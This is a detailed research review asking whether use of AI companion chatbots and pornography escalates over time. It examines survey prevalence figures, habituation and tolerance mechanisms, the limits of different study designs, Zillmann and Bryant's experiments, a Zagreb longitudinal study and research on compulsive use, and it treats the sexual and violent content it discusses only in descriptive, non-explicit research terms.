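# Does Use of AI Companions and Sexual Content Escalate? The Evidence and What It Justifies

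## What does it mean to say that use escalates?

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for company, emotional support, romance or sexual role-play, whether or not its maker built it for that. Some products are designed for this, such as Replika, which gives each user a lasting "friend" or partner, and Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. Other people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT in the same way, and other AI tools produce sexual text, pictures and video on request. Parents, clinicians and lawmakers worry that people who use these systems will need more of them, or more extreme forms of them, over time. People have long made the same claim about pornography, gambling and video games, where researchers still dispute it. The right response depends on what is said to escalate, since a daily time limit addresses growing hours of use but not a drift towards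 violent material.

### AI companions and their users

Companions and assistants are hard to separate in practice. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) surveyed 202 people and interviewed 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika. It found people using Replika for help with writing and confiding their troubles to ChatGPT.

Personalization is what most distinguishes companions from older media. It means adapting a system to one user through memory of past conversations, characters that the user picks or writes, an adjustable personality, or content made to order. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) includes a high level of personalization as a common trait in its definition of an AI companion. Among the American companion users in Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 28% had told their chatbot how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customized its personality.

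How many people use companions depends heavily on who counts as a user. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a trial. A third (33%) said they had turned to AI for company, conversation or comfort at least once in the previous twelve months; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among the people who reported any such use, 68% had used general-purpose assistants and 5% had used products designed as companions, and respondents could choose several products. A chart caption in the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* makes clear that these two percentages exclude non-users. Roughly 2% of all the adults surveyed had therefore used dedicated companions, while a little over a fifth had used general assistants for companionship.

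Even the 33% may be too high. Kirk and colleagues matched their sample to the census on age, gender and race, but everyone in it came from a paid online panel and had signed up for a study that involved talking to AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* gives a similar figure, 31%, but that is a share of regular chatbot users only.

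In May 2026, Elon University estimated that 27% of adult internet users in the United States were AI companion users. It counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Only 20% of that group had turned to a chatbot when lonely, and 9% had used one for romantic chat, or about 5% and a little over 2% of adult internet users. Those shares come from 1,000 companion users in a YouGov online panel, with a margin of error of 3.7 points (Rainie and Husser, 2026, method note to *The Rise of AI Companions*). Companion use seems more common among young people. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third had used AI as a companion, according to Gault (2026) in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

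So the broad group is large, while a few per cent of adults use products built for intimacy or use any chatbot for romance. Fears about escalation mostly concern this smaller group, but the headline percentages mostly describe the broad one.

### Four meanings of one word

Escalation can mean any of four things. Rising use means that the same person spends more time or money, or opens more sessions. Content escalation means that the same person moves towards more extreme or illegal material. Deepening attachment is growing reliance on a companion, or growing distress at losing it. Problematic use is use that a person cannot control and that continues despite harm. It is a condition rather than a change, but writers on the subject often treat it as the endpoint of escalation.

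People can spend more time with an AI companion without the content of their chats changing, and without becoming dependent or being harmed. Suppose Marta, a nurse, chats with a companion in the evenings. When she moves to night shifts, her chats grow from twenty minutes a day to two hours because she is awake while her friends sleep. She still talks about the same things, forgets the app entirely on holiday, and nothing in her life suffers.

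Content can also escalate without extra use or attachment. Suppose the same user stays at twenty minutes, but over a year her romantic role-play moves from candlelit dinners to scenes of serious violence. She would still delete the app if it bored her.

Or the minutes and the subject matter both stay the same, but the evening chat comes to mean more to her. When the company announces that it is closing the service, she grieves for weeks, though a log of her sessions would have shown no change.

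In the last version, Marta's use is problematic but has not escalated. She has talked until three in the morning since her first week, has tried four times to stop, and has had two warnings at work. But her hours never grow, the conversation stays small talk, and another chatbot would suit her just as well.

Attachment in particular can go unnoticed until the service is interrupted. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that during one June outage of Character.AI, people posted on a Reddit forum for its users at more than 30 times the usual hourly rate. Many posts during outages described anxiety, restlessness, lost sleep or neglected responsibilities. Any popular service draws complaints when it breaks, and people who post on a fan forum are unlikely to be typical users. The accounts of withdrawal are harder to explain as ordinary annoyance, but they don't show how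 common the reaction is.

Questionnaires can blur these distinctions. The Brief Pornography Screener, a five-question test for problematic use, doesn't ask about needing more or stronger material. *Problematic pornography use and novel patterns of escalating use* (Ince, Albertella and colleagues, 2024) therefore borrowed three questions on this from the Problematic Pornography Consumption Scale, which treats that need as one component of the problem. Because those questions count toward the total score on the longer scale, a finding that high scorers need ever more pornography is partly a result of how the scale is scored.

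### Mechanisms that might drive it

Habituation is a weaker response to the same stimulus after repeated exposure. Someone who moves in beside a railway line is startled by the first trains but sleeps through them after a few weeks. The response recovers, at least partly, after a period without the stimulus. Unlike simple tiredness, habituation also lifts when the stimulus changes, so a person who sleeps through the trains will still wake to a dripping tap. With an AI companion, the response to a character's compliments or a particular sexual scenario might fade, and a new character or plot might restore it.

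Tolerance means needing more of something, or a stronger form of it, to get the same effect. It combines habituation, in which the response fades, with the goal of getting the old response back. Ince and colleagues divide tolerance into a quantitative kind (more time) and a qualitative kind (more stimulating genres). In their two samples of men who use pornography, 2,300 in all, the two kinds were only moderately correlated (about 0.4 after controlling for the men's other answers, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Qualitative tolerance is central to what may be called the content progression thesis, the claim that pornography use leads to ever more extreme material because users become satiated. Ince and colleagues note that researchers still disagree over whether such escalation reflects addiction.

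Use can also rise without the user trying to recover lost pleasure. Wanting is the drive to seek an experience, liking is the pleasure it gives, and one can grow without the other. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge based a theory of drug addiction on this distinction. In their account, repeated use makes the brain's motivational system more reactive to the drug and to the cues that surround it, such as a place, a person or a time of day. Each cue then sets off a stronger urge, but the pleasure of the drug does not grow with the urge and may shrink. For a companion, the cue could be a notification or the hour at which the user usually logs on. Kirk and colleagues looked for a gap between wanting and liking in people who talked for a month to chatbots with more or less relationship-seeking behaviour (an AI's warmth, claimed feelings, self-disclosure and signs of investment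 in the user), and found early signs of one.

The psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed another mechanism in 1974, the opponent process. On their theory, a strong emotional reaction sets off an opposite reaction that starts later and fades more slowly. Repetition strengthens the opposing reaction but leaves the original one largely unchanged. In an invented example, an early session gives 10 units of pleasure, which an opposing reaction of 2 reduces to 8. When the session ends, the user sits at −2 for a while. After many sessions the opposing reaction has grown to 7, so a session yields only 3 and the user drops to −7 afterwards. By then, the main reason to open the app again is to relieve the low it caused.

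Evidence for that pattern in sexual media is thin. *Quantifying Opponent Process Dynamics in Pornography Use and Masturbation* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) followed 22 people who recorded their mood and cravings before, during and after sexual activity over four weeks. Moods followed the opponent pattern in participants who morally disapproved of their own pornography use, and the dips typically lasted several hours. Guilt could cause such a dip without any opponent process, and 22 people are too few to settle the matter.

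Unpredictable rewards make behavior more persistent. Laboratory animals press a lever steadily when food arrives after a varying number of presses, and they keep pressing for a long time after the food stops. The usual explanation is that when failures were always common, a run of them is weak evidence that the rewards have ended. Slot machines pay out on this kind of schedule. A chatbot's replies also vary in quality, and many services let users regenerate a reply until they get a good one. This mechanism helps explain why a session lasts longer than the user intended, but not why sessions should grow longer over months or their content more extreme.

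### Ten exposures, worked through

Simple arithmetic shows how little habituation settles when taken alone. Let the response to a stimulus after n exposures be

r = r₀·e^(−kn)

where r₀ is the response on first meeting it and k sets how fast it fades. Take r₀ as 100 and k as 0.1, a value picked to keep the sums easy. After five exposures 61 is left, after seven about half, after ten 37 and after twenty 14.

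The formula doesn't determine what Marta does when the experience is worth 37 to her. She may stop. If calling a friend is worth a steady 40 to her, the companion becomes worth less than the call at the tenth exposure, and she gradually stops using it. Habituation has then reduced her use, as it presumably does with many apps that people download and forget.

She may use more. Suppose she insists on 100 units of enjoyment every evening. On the evening after her tenth exposure, three sessions are enough, at 37, 33 and 30 units. But each session is also another exposure, so she needs five sessions the next evening and nine the evening after that. On the fourth evening she cannot reach 100, because even endless sessions would add up to only about 71. In this model, a user who tries to recover the old effect with more of the same stimulus fails within days. A rise in use that lasts for months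 must have another cause, such as rest between sessions, new material, or a wanting that no longer depends on pleasure.

Or she may look for something new. If a new character restores the full response, and she changes character every seven sessions, her average response stays at about 76 for as long as she keeps doing so. She spends no more time than before, and the new characters don't have to be more extreme than the old ones. Her search for novelty leads to content escalation only if her dulled response to one scenario spreads to everything of similar strength, so that only something stronger works. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does spread, and boredom alone doesn't show that users will seek out more extreme content.

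### The rival account: people who differed from the start

Self-selection can also produce data that look like escalation. People may differ in the strength and breadth of their interests before they open an app, and those with stronger or wider interests may use it more from the start. On this account, heavy users have the most unusual tastes because the same underlying trait leads to both, and use has not changed anyone's tastes.

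Self-selection can even look like change over time. Mild material is the easiest to find, so a person with wide interests will tend to meet it first and rarer kinds later, and may remember the sequence as a progression. Average use can also rise when no individual's use does. Suppose a service has 100 users, 80 of whom talk for ten minutes a day and 20 for an hour, for an average of 20 minutes. Six months later, 60 of the light users have lost interest and left, and everyone else talks for as long as before. The average among those who remain is now 35 minutes, a rise of 75%.

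Several observations would distinguish the two accounts. If heavy and light users already differ in their first week and the gap stays the same, the difference predates use. If they start level and then diverge, something happened during use. A satiated user should get bored of earlier material and abandon it, whereas a user with wide interests should keep enjoying it while adding new kinds. Habituation fades during a break but a settled taste does not, so someone who returns after two months away and is content with milder content was probably habituated. The most direct test would assign exposure at random and see whether later preferences change with it.

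Both accounts can be true of the same population, and even of the same person, since someone with strong interests may use more from the start and then also habituate. It matters how much of the pattern each explains, because a design change that slows habituation will do little for people whose habits were fixed when they arrived.

### What different kinds of study can show

Most of what anyone knows about companions comes from cross-sectional surveys, in which researchers question each person once. Such a survey can show how common something is and what goes along with it, but not which came first. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a companion were lonelier. Its researchers, as Gault reports, said they could not tell whether loneliness had led to the AI use, the AI had affected the young people's social lives, or something else lay behind both. Similarly, Elon University's finding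 that 24% of companion users would miss their chatbot "a lot" describes attachment in May 2026, but does not show whether that attachment had grown, shrunk or stayed steady since the first week.

Researchers sometimes try to recover the missing history by asking people to remember it. Ince and colleagues asked about qualitative tolerance by having respondents rate how often they had gradually watched more "extreme" pornography "because the porn I watched before was less satisfying". To agree, a man must recall a change over months or years, judge that the newer material was more extreme, and identify his own motive. Someone with wide interests who saw the milder material first could sincerely say yes. These recollections are still useful, because only the person himself knows whether the old material became less satisfying, but people's current beliefs about their past affect how they remember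 it. Those who think of themselves as addicted may fit their memories into a story of decline.

Usage logs don't depend on users' memory. A company knows to the minute how long each account was active, and it may look for a marker of harm, a usage pattern taken as a sign that a user may be in trouble, such as chats that run through the night. But logs don't record why someone uses the service or what they do elsewhere. In Elon University's survey, 47% of companion users regularly used two or more chatbots, so a sudden rise in someone's use of one service may mean that they switched from another.

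A longitudinal study measures the same people more than once. Observing escalation as defined here requires at least this, because every definition concerns change in one person. With several measurements, researchers can also test whether a month of heavier use tends to come before or after a month of stronger attachment. They cannot rule out an outside event that affects both. For example, a bereavement may lead someone to start using an AI companion and also make them lonelier, and the data will show companion use followed by loneliness. Dropout is another problem, because people who quit the app and people whose lives are falling apart are both likely to stop answering.

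Randomized trials deal with the outside event by assigning people to groups at random. Kirk and colleagues built five versions of one chatbot that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship, and randomly assigned around 400 people to each. Bereavements, lonely spells and strong prior interests should then be spread about evenly across the groups, so any later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the chatbot. The same researchers also compared people who talked to the AI for four weeks with others who had a single session, but they did not assign people to those two studies at random, and they warn against reading that comparison as causal.

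Trials have other limits. No ethics committee would let researchers assign people to illegal material or to suspected harm, so researchers can only observe the worst forms of content escalation. Trials are also short, and companies may have replaced the product by the time the results are out. A trial's design can also prevent it from detecting a change. Kirk and colleagues had everyone talk for five to ten minutes each weekday, which made the groups comparable and let the researchers track liking and attachment from week to week, but also fixed the amount of use in advance. To learn whether a companion makes people use it more, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different companions and let them talk for as long as they liked.

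## Do most pornography users move to more extreme material?

Most pornography users probably don't move to more extreme material, although researchers have followed too few adults for long enough to be sure. According to the content progression thesis, users seek stronger material once they are satiated. Laboratory studies have repeatedly shown that arousal fades when people see the same thing over and over, but there is much less evidence that people respond by moving to stronger material. The main experimental evidence that they do comes from work in the 1980s by two American communication researchers, Dolf Zillmann and Jennings Bryant.

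### Zillmann and Bryant's experiments

Most earlier experimenters had shown people pornography once and tested them immediately afterwards. Zillmann and Bryant wanted repeated exposure and a delay before the test, so that they would detect only lasting effects. Zillmann's *Effects of Prolonged Consumption of Pornography* (1986) summarized their work for a workshop that the US Surgeon General convened.

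In the first experiment, male and female students came to six weekly sessions. One group watched six short explicit films per session, nearly five hours in total. Another watched three explicit and three ordinary films, and a third watched only ordinary ones. The explicit films showed consenting heterosexual sex without bondage or violence. A week after the last session, all the students watched three more films. One was merely suggestive, one showed common sexual acts in detail, and one showed sadomasochism and sex with animals. Zillmann and Bryant measured blood pressure as a sign of excitement and asked the students how repelled they felt and how much they enjoyed each film.

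Heavy exposure had dulled the students' response to common pornography and, to a lesser degree, to the suggestive film. To Zillmann's surprise, it had not dulled their response to the unusual film. The heavy viewers also rated the unusual film more favorably than the other students did, while their enjoyment of the common one had not risen. The results were much the same a week later. The students had become habituated to similar material but not to stronger material, which is roughly what content escalation would require.

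In the next experiment, Zillmann and Bryant tested what people would choose to watch. Students and other adults watched an hour of either common, nonviolent pornography or innocuous material every week for six weeks. Two weeks later they returned to the laboratory, were told there would be a delay, and waited in an assistant's office with a video player and cassettes that included general-release films, common pornography, bondage, sadomasochism and bestiality. The researchers discreetly recorded what each person put on. Men who had watched common pornography for the six weeks showed almost no interest in more of it and chose the less common kinds nearly every time. Women showed the same preference, but much more weakly. Zillmann concluded that consumers would, as a rule, move on to extreme material. He added that they might then reach a dead end and return to whatever they remembered enjoying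 most, but people who cite him often omit this.

This experiment is stronger than most later research on the question because it had a control group and recorded behavior instead of opinions. But the unusual tapes were both unfamiliar and more extreme than the previous six weeks' viewing, so the design can't separate the effect of novelty from that of extremity. Zillmann suspected that curiosity influenced young viewers more than habituation did. One choice in a waiting room also doesn't show what people watched at home over the following months. And many of the nonstudent adults withdrew once they learned what the research involved, so those who stayed were presumably more at ease with pornography.

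In related work, Zillmann and Bryant had found that heavy viewers recommended shorter prison terms for a rapist in a mock trial, but Daniel Linz and Carol Krafka each ran similar experiments and found no appreciable difference in punishment. Critics suggested that participants had guessed the link between the films and the trial because the same experimenter ran both in the same building. When Bryant changed both the experimenter and the building, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Participants' guesses therefore seem to have had some influence on this line of work, and they could also have influenced which tapes people chose in the laboratory office.

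*Report of the Surgeon General's Workshop on Pornography and Public Health* (Mulvey and Haugaard, 1986) records the panel's agreement that prolonged use makes people think unusual sexual practices are more common, and notes that only one experiment had tested this directly. This conclusion about what people believe others do doesn't show that they come to want those practices themselves.

### What fades in the laboratory

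Fifteen years earlier, researchers working for a US government commission had taken habituation to suggest nearly the opposite, that interest in pornography corrects itself. As Zillmann recounts, Howard, Reifler and Liptzin gave male students access to pornographic films, photographs and books in 15 sessions over three weeks. The men were keen on the films at first but soon lost interest. New material in the eleventh session didn't fully revive their interest, and they said they were bored. Their erections in response to a test film were weaker at the end of the three weeks and had only partly recovered eight weeks later.

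Zillmann objected that the men had run out of films and may not have wanted to look too eager, since they had to log their own viewing. He also pointed out that pornography kept selling. These are fair objections to the claim that people give up pornography, but they don't undermine the finding, shared by both sides, of a loss of arousal that lasted weeks.

Later experimenters mostly worked within a single session, with tighter controls. In *The habituation of sexual arousal* (1985), O'Donohue and Geer found that men's arousal fell with repeated exposure to the same erotic material, even after allowing for physical fatigue. They also tested whether moderately strong material loses its effect faster than very strong material, which would give users a reason to prefer the strong kind. The men's own ratings of their arousal partly supported this, but measurements of their erections did not.

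Koukounas and Over then investigated why the response fades. In *Habituation and dishabituation of male sexual arousal* (1993), 16 men repeatedly watched one segment of an erotic film or returned to one fantasy. As their arousal fell, they also felt less absorbed in the scene. In *Changes in the magnitude of the eyeblink startle response during habituation* (2000), the researchers played sudden bursts of noise while men watched a repeated segment. The men blinked harder at the noise as the film grew familiar, which suggests that it was holding less of their attention. A new segment restored both arousal and absorption. In the three experiments of *Habituation of male sexual arousal* (2001), arousal stayed fairly stable across repetitions once the researchers statistically controlled for the loss of absorption. That adjustment may overcorrect, since lower arousal probably makes a film less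 absorbing. Still, the men seem to have stopped paying attention to something predictable, and nothing suggests that they had become harder to arouse in general.

According to the introduction to *Auditory Cues Alter the Magnitude and Valence of Subjective Sexual Arousal* (2024), both women and men habituate to repeated sexual images, and their response recovers when the images or their context change unexpectedly.

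A new film doesn't have to be more extreme to restore a viewer's response. In one experiment, men and women watched the same explicit film daily for four days and felt worse about it each time. Their feelings returned to the starting level whether the next film showed the same actors doing something else or new actors doing the same things. In another experiment, men watched varied films in five sessions on separate days, and their arousal did not decline from one session to the next. Ordinary online use is more like the second experiment than like repeated viewing of one clip, because anyone who tires of a clip can find thousands of others that are no more extreme.

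A decline in response within a session is therefore weak evidence about the effects of years of use. Zillmann and Howard both recorded dulled responses that lasted for weeks, so longer-lasting habituation is possible. But to support the escalation thesis, researchers would have to show that habituation builds up over years, covers whole categories of material, and leads users to seek more extreme material. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

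Brain scans also suggest a possible link between habituation and the search for novelty. *Novelty, conditioning and attentional bias to sexual rewards* (Banca, Morris and colleagues, 2016) compared 22 men who could not control their sexual behavior, mainly their use of online pornography, with 40 male volunteers. Participants first studied pictures of undressed women, clothed women and furniture. They then chose repeatedly between a familiar picture and a new one. Both paid £1 half the time, so the choices reflected only preference. The compulsive men favored new pictures of undressed women more than they favored new pictures of furniture. The volunteers showed a similar preference for new pictures of clothed women.

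Twenty men from each group also saw five sexual images eight times each in a scanner. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in responding to new and important events, fell faster in the compulsive men. Men with a faster drop also tended to prefer new sexual images more strongly (a correlation of about 0.4). *Is Internet Pornography Causing Sexual Dysfunctions?* (2016), a review with clinical reports, treats this as strong evidence that rapid habituation drives the search for novelty. That reading fits the data, but each man had only one scan, so his fast habituation may have come before or after his heavy use. The new pictures were no more extreme than the old ones, and Banca and colleagues describe them as erotic rather than explicit.

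### Two years of surveys in Zagreb

More than thirty years after Zillmann and Bryant proposed the thesis, nobody had followed the same people over time to see whether their tastes became more extreme. Landripet, Buško and Štulhofer (2019) did this in *Testing the content progression thesis*. In March 2015 they began recruiting students from 59 high schools in and around Zagreb, and they surveyed them online about every six months until April 2017. The analysis covers the 248 boys who answered at least three of the five surveys and who were 16 on average at the start.

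The boys reported how often they used pornography on a scale from 1 (never) to 8 (several times a day). They also answered two yes/no questions about whether the material they usually watched showed "a person who appears to be forced or coerced into doing something" or "a person who suffers or is in pain". Each boy's score for coercive or violent content was his number of yes answers (0, 1 or 2).

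Landripet and colleagues analyzed the answers using latent growth curve modelling, which gives each boy a starting level and a rate of change, and estimates the average of each and how much individuals vary around it. They modelled frequency and content together to test whether the boys whose use grew fastest were also those whose preference for violent material grew fastest, as the content progression thesis predicts.

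Landripet and colleagues found no sign of a move to more extreme material. On average, use rose by 0.10 points per wave on the eight-point scale. The preference for coercive or violent material fell by 0.02 points per wave on its 0–2 scale, a statistically significant decline that they considered practically negligible. The rates of change in use and in preference were not significantly linked.

Landripet and colleagues report that the share of boys with the preference was highest in the first wave, at 8.1%, and lowest in the fourth, at 4.6%. These percentages seem to count only boys who said yes to both questions. The average score in the first wave was 0.33, which means that at least one boy in six, about twice 8.1%, said yes to at least one question. Because scores could only be 0, 1 or 2, the published averages and standard deviations determine how many boys said yes once and how many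 said yes twice. By this calculation, 8% of boys said yes twice in the first wave and 5% in the fourth, close to the published percentages. The last two columns of the table apply the same calculation to every wave. The results could be off by about a percentage point because the published figures are rounded.

| Wave | Average frequency of use (1–8) | Average content score (0–2) | Yes to one question (calculated) | Yes to both (calculated) |
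|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.66 | 0.33 | 17% | 8% |
| 2 | 5.32 | 0.24 | 7% | 8% |
| 3 | 5.26 | 0.27 | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 5.34 | 0.17 | 7% | 5% |
| 5 | 5.64 | 0.28 | 6% | 11% |

On this reading, the average fell because fewer boys gave a single yes. The small group who said yes to both questions grew from 8% to 11%, but that is only about seven boys in 248 and could easily be chance, so it is not evidence of escalation. Still, because that group didn't shrink, the fall from 8.1% to 4.6% that popular accounts often quote is weaker evidence against the escalation thesis than it looks. The better evidence against it is that boys whose use grew didn't become noticeably more likely to watch violent material.

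One result could be consistent with the escalation thesis. Boys who used pornography more often in the first wave showed a smaller decline in their preference for coercive or violent content (a correlation of 0.40), and heavy use may have sustained that preference. Landripet and colleagues think it more likely that frequent users have more varied interests, and say that the result neither supports nor refutes the thesis.

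The study also relied on two yes/no questions, so a boy who moved from rough sex to brutal scenes would have answered yes both times and shown no change. For ethical reasons, the researchers asked about few genres, so they could not see progression towards other kinds of extreme material. As the boys gained sexual experience, they may have changed their minds about what looks like coercion. The sample was too small to analyze the heaviest users separately, and any minority who escalate would most likely be in that group.

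Attrition is another worry. Of the 2,655 girls and boys who registered, 42% were boys, so the 248 boys are fewer than a quarter of those who signed up. They resembled the others in initial use and preferences and differed only in having somewhat better grades, but that comparison can't show whether the boys who dropped out changed differently afterwards.

The Zagreb panel would miss any progression that happened before the first survey or began in the boys' twenties. *The Landscape of Pornography Use by Men in the United States* (Way, Grubbs and Kraus, 2026) puts the international median age of first viewing at about 13, so many of the boys had probably been watching for several years before the first survey. Landripet and colleagues consider later progression unlikely because the preference was already declining, but given the table, that argument is not very strong.

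### Different people, different directions

Averages can hide people whose use is changing in opposite directions. Landripet and colleagues report the results of a study by Doornwaard and three colleagues that followed Dutch adolescents for 18 months. Pornography use rose strongly among 22% of the boys, who had started with almost none, and fell among 20%, who had started relatively high. Another 35% of the boys and 92% of the girls used pornography rarely throughout. Adolescents with more interest in sex and more permissive views were more likely to increase their use.

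Some of this movement is to be expected, since a boy who hardly watches pornography has little room to cut back, and one who watches a lot is more likely to do so. Many of the boys whose use rose were also probably just starting to watch, as teenagers do. But one boy in five cut back from fairly heavy use, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency for use to grow. Doornwaard and colleagues measured how often the adolescents watched, not what they watched, so their results are only indirect evidence on whether users move to more extreme material.

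School figures can mislead in a similar way. Way and colleagues cite a study of 2,539 American pupils in which the share who had recently viewed pornography rose from 15.7% to 29.0% between late 2017 and late 2019. That share would rise if more pupils started watching as they got older, even if nobody who already watched increased their use.

The closest support for the thesis in this age group comes from another study that Landripet and colleagues discuss. Laura Vandenbosch found that younger adolescents saw more pornography with affectionate themes, while older ones saw more with themes of dominance. She cautiously suggested that this might reflect progression. However, exposure to violent pornography was unrelated to age, and she did not analyze how individuals' preferences changed. Older teenagers may also be curious about different things for reasons unrelated to satiation.

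Adults' tastes seem to differ mainly in breadth. *Do People Who Watch Porn Seek More Extreme Content Over Time?* (Lehmiller, 2020) describes a study in which more than 2,000 people rated how arousing they found 27 categories of pornography. People aroused by unusual categories were aroused by nearly all the others too, which fits wide interests better than satiation. But the study measured each person only once, and someone whose tastes had expanded over ten years would give the same ratings if he still liked what he started with.

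Older evidence for escalation has a related weakness. In *Do Porn Users Seek Out More Extreme Content Over Time?*, written for the Kinsey Institute, Lehmiller notes that a few small studies had supported the idea, but all of them questioned people only once and relied on memory. Some people with problematic use do report needing stronger material, and they deserve separate attention, but they are a minority of users.

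The prevalence figures are also evidence against the idea that most users progress, at least to violent material. Miller, Raggatt and McBain's (2020) review of research on adult men found that more than 80% had used pornography at some point and that about half of those aged 25 or under used it weekly. Fewer than 10% of younger men had accessed violent pornography in the past year. If most users moved towards violent material within a few years of starting, far more of these men should have reached it. The true share could well be higher, because people disagree about what counts as violent and some won't admit to watching it, but it would have to be several times higher for most users to be progressing to violent material.

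The videos available on pornography sites support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Shor and Seida, cited by Landripet and colleagues, analyzed videos uploaded to Pornhub over a decade in which access to online pornography grew enormously. They found no consistent increase in violent content, and the violent segments in newer videos were shorter. People who wanted harsher material may have gone to other sites, so this is weak evidence about any individual.

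The minority who do prefer violent material may have differed from the start. The psychologist Neil Malamuth's confluence model traces sexual aggression to a combination of traits and experiences, such as hostility towards women and an abusive upbringing. According to the model, such men seek out violent pornography, which raises the risk of sexual aggression mainly among them. Landripet and colleagues favor models of this kind over simple satiation, although their data did not include the traits needed to test one.

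### What is missing for adults

Long-term research on adults is scarce. Way and colleagues describe longitudinal studies as rare, and of the 44 studies that followed adolescents in a recent review they summarize, only four were American. Several of the best-known studies of American adults over time rely on the General Social Survey, which asks whether people have seen an X-rated movie in the past year. In 2022, 43% of men said yes, but 65% reported looking at pornography when a broader question included websites. Neither question measures changes in the kind of material people watch.

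Researchers who have tracked how much pornography adults use have found little sign of a general increase. Grubbs and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative American sample in 2019 and several times in 2020, when lockdowns kept people at home and popular sites made premium content free. Use and problematic use generally stayed level or fell. The study covers about a year during an unusual period, but rising use should have been easiest to see under those conditions.

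Researchers studying longer periods have had to rely on people's memories. Willoughby and colleagues asked 908 American adults whether they had viewed pornography in each year of their lives from the age of seven. Some recalled starting young and continuing through adulthood, while others recalled starting young but easing off in their mid to late twenties. The average age of the second group was only 24, so many had not yet reached the age at which the decline appears. Respondents also gave only a yes or no for each year, so someone who went from one mild video a month to hours of violent material every night would give the same answers as someone whose habits never changed.

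## What do people with compulsive or illegal pornography use show about escalation?

Many people who cannot control their pornography use say they came to need more of it, and somewhat fewer say they came to need stronger material. Researchers have nearly always collected these reports after the fact, from people already in difficulty. The few studies that measured the same people repeatedly found more stability than growth. Many people who have viewed illegal material also say they progressed to it from legal pornography, but this may still be true of very few people who use legal pornography.

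### Tolerance among people who struggle to stop

Ince and colleagues surveyed 1,356 American and 944 British men to find out which habits go with a loss of control over pornography use. The men completed the Brief Pornography Screener and answered questions about tolerance, binges, delaying orgasm to prolong a session and switching between videos. The study used network analysis, which links each pair of answers by the correlation that remains after allowing for all the other answers. Spending more and more time on pornography had the strongest connections in the network, and its link to the total screener score was 0.46 in both countries. The next strongest link to that score, for binges, was only 0.06 in the American sample and 0.14 in the British one. A move to more extreme material therefore had little direct connection with loss of control once the analysis allowed for rising time.

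The screener asks whether people use pornography more than they want to, which is close to asking about rising time. Ince and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without that question and the one on failed attempts to cut back, and rising time remained central. But the men answered only once, so the network can't show whether rising time comes before or after loss of control. Most of them also reported little tolerance, whether that meant needing more pornography or moving to more extreme material. On a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (almost all the time), the average answers were 2.4 and about 2.5, respectively.

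Interviews give a better idea of how this happens. For *Online Sex Addiction*, Blinka, Ševčíková and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 Czech and Slovak men in treatment. Fourteen described spending more and more time on pornography, with sessions that typically lengthened from one hour to more than eight. Ten described looking for more intense material, and three reported no tolerance. The men mostly searched for extreme material late in a long session, when they had put off orgasm for hours and ordinary videos no longer excited them. Blinka and colleagues write that this did not lastingly change the men's sexual preferences, although they also mention three men who had come to prefer coercive practices.

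This resembles the fading that laboratory researchers have recorded within a session. The growth in hours was also limited, because the men usually became satiated, stopped for a few weeks and then went back. Their problems tended to worsen in the first years after school, when they had a lot of unstructured time, and then level off for years.

Other people describe a lasting change. Ince, Fontenelle and colleagues collected written accounts from 67 people who considered their use problematic for *Clarifying and extending our understanding of problematic pornography use* (2023). Many said they had needed more time or stronger content to make up for a fading response, and few attributed the change to curiosity. A 25-year-old man wrote, "I have looked at things that I would have once found disgusting."

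These researchers had turned away 74 other volunteers because pornography had caused them no negative consequences. That was right for a study of problematic use, but it means we don't know how many of the 74 had also moved to stronger material without harm. Some of the 67 participants came from online recovery communities, where members read one another's stories of escalation and may learn to tell their own in the same way.

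### Following people over time

Engelhardt, Geppert and colleagues (2025), in *Problematic pornography use and psychological distress*, gave the same screener to 4,363 American adults three times in a year. Scores six months apart correlated at 0.71 and 0.73, and most people stayed in the clinical category they started in. The statistical model also separated each person's usual level from temporary changes. When people scored above their usual level, roughly 40% of the excess remained six months later. If losing control generally led to further loss of control, the excess should have stayed the same or grown.

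The study also found that people with more problematic use were more anxious and depressed. The correlation between people's usual levels of problematic use and distress was 0.96, almost perfect. But a temporary rise in one predicted a slight fall in the other six months later. This fits better with some people being prone to both problems than with each problem making the other worse.

The results are less informative about the people who most worry clinicians. In a representative survey that Ince and colleagues cite, 11% of American men and 3% of women said they felt addicted to pornography. A finding about most adults therefore mainly describes people who had no problem and didn't develop one, and a severe minority could have got worse without changing the averages much. The screener also measures loss of control, not the kind of material people watch. According to PsyPost's *Problematic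 porn use remains stable over time*, the study did not examine how often people watched either.

The pandemic panel that Grubbs, Perry and colleagues describe in *Porndemic?* (2021) showed no general worsening either.

Daily diaries could catch changes that surveys six months apart miss. In Borgogna, Vaughn and colleagues' *Differences in cross-sectional and daily diary problematic pornography use correlates* (2025), 113 American men were asked to answer questions every day for two weeks and returned 1,240 of a possible 1,582 reports. Those who watched more had more trouble controlling their use. Depression at the start did not predict trouble controlling use on its own, but the link between watching more and having trouble was stronger among the more depressed men. Because the main result compares men's two-week totals, it doesn't show whether a heavy day weakens control or weak control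 leads to a heavy day. Two weeks is also too short to show tolerance building up.

### The dispute over addiction

Clinicians disagree about whether to call this condition an addiction, and tolerance is one of the main points in dispute. Blinka and colleagues compare three models of out-of-control sexual behavior: addiction, compulsion and hypersexuality. In all three, sex dominates the person's life, attempts at control fail and harm follows. Only the addiction model also includes tolerance and withdrawal.

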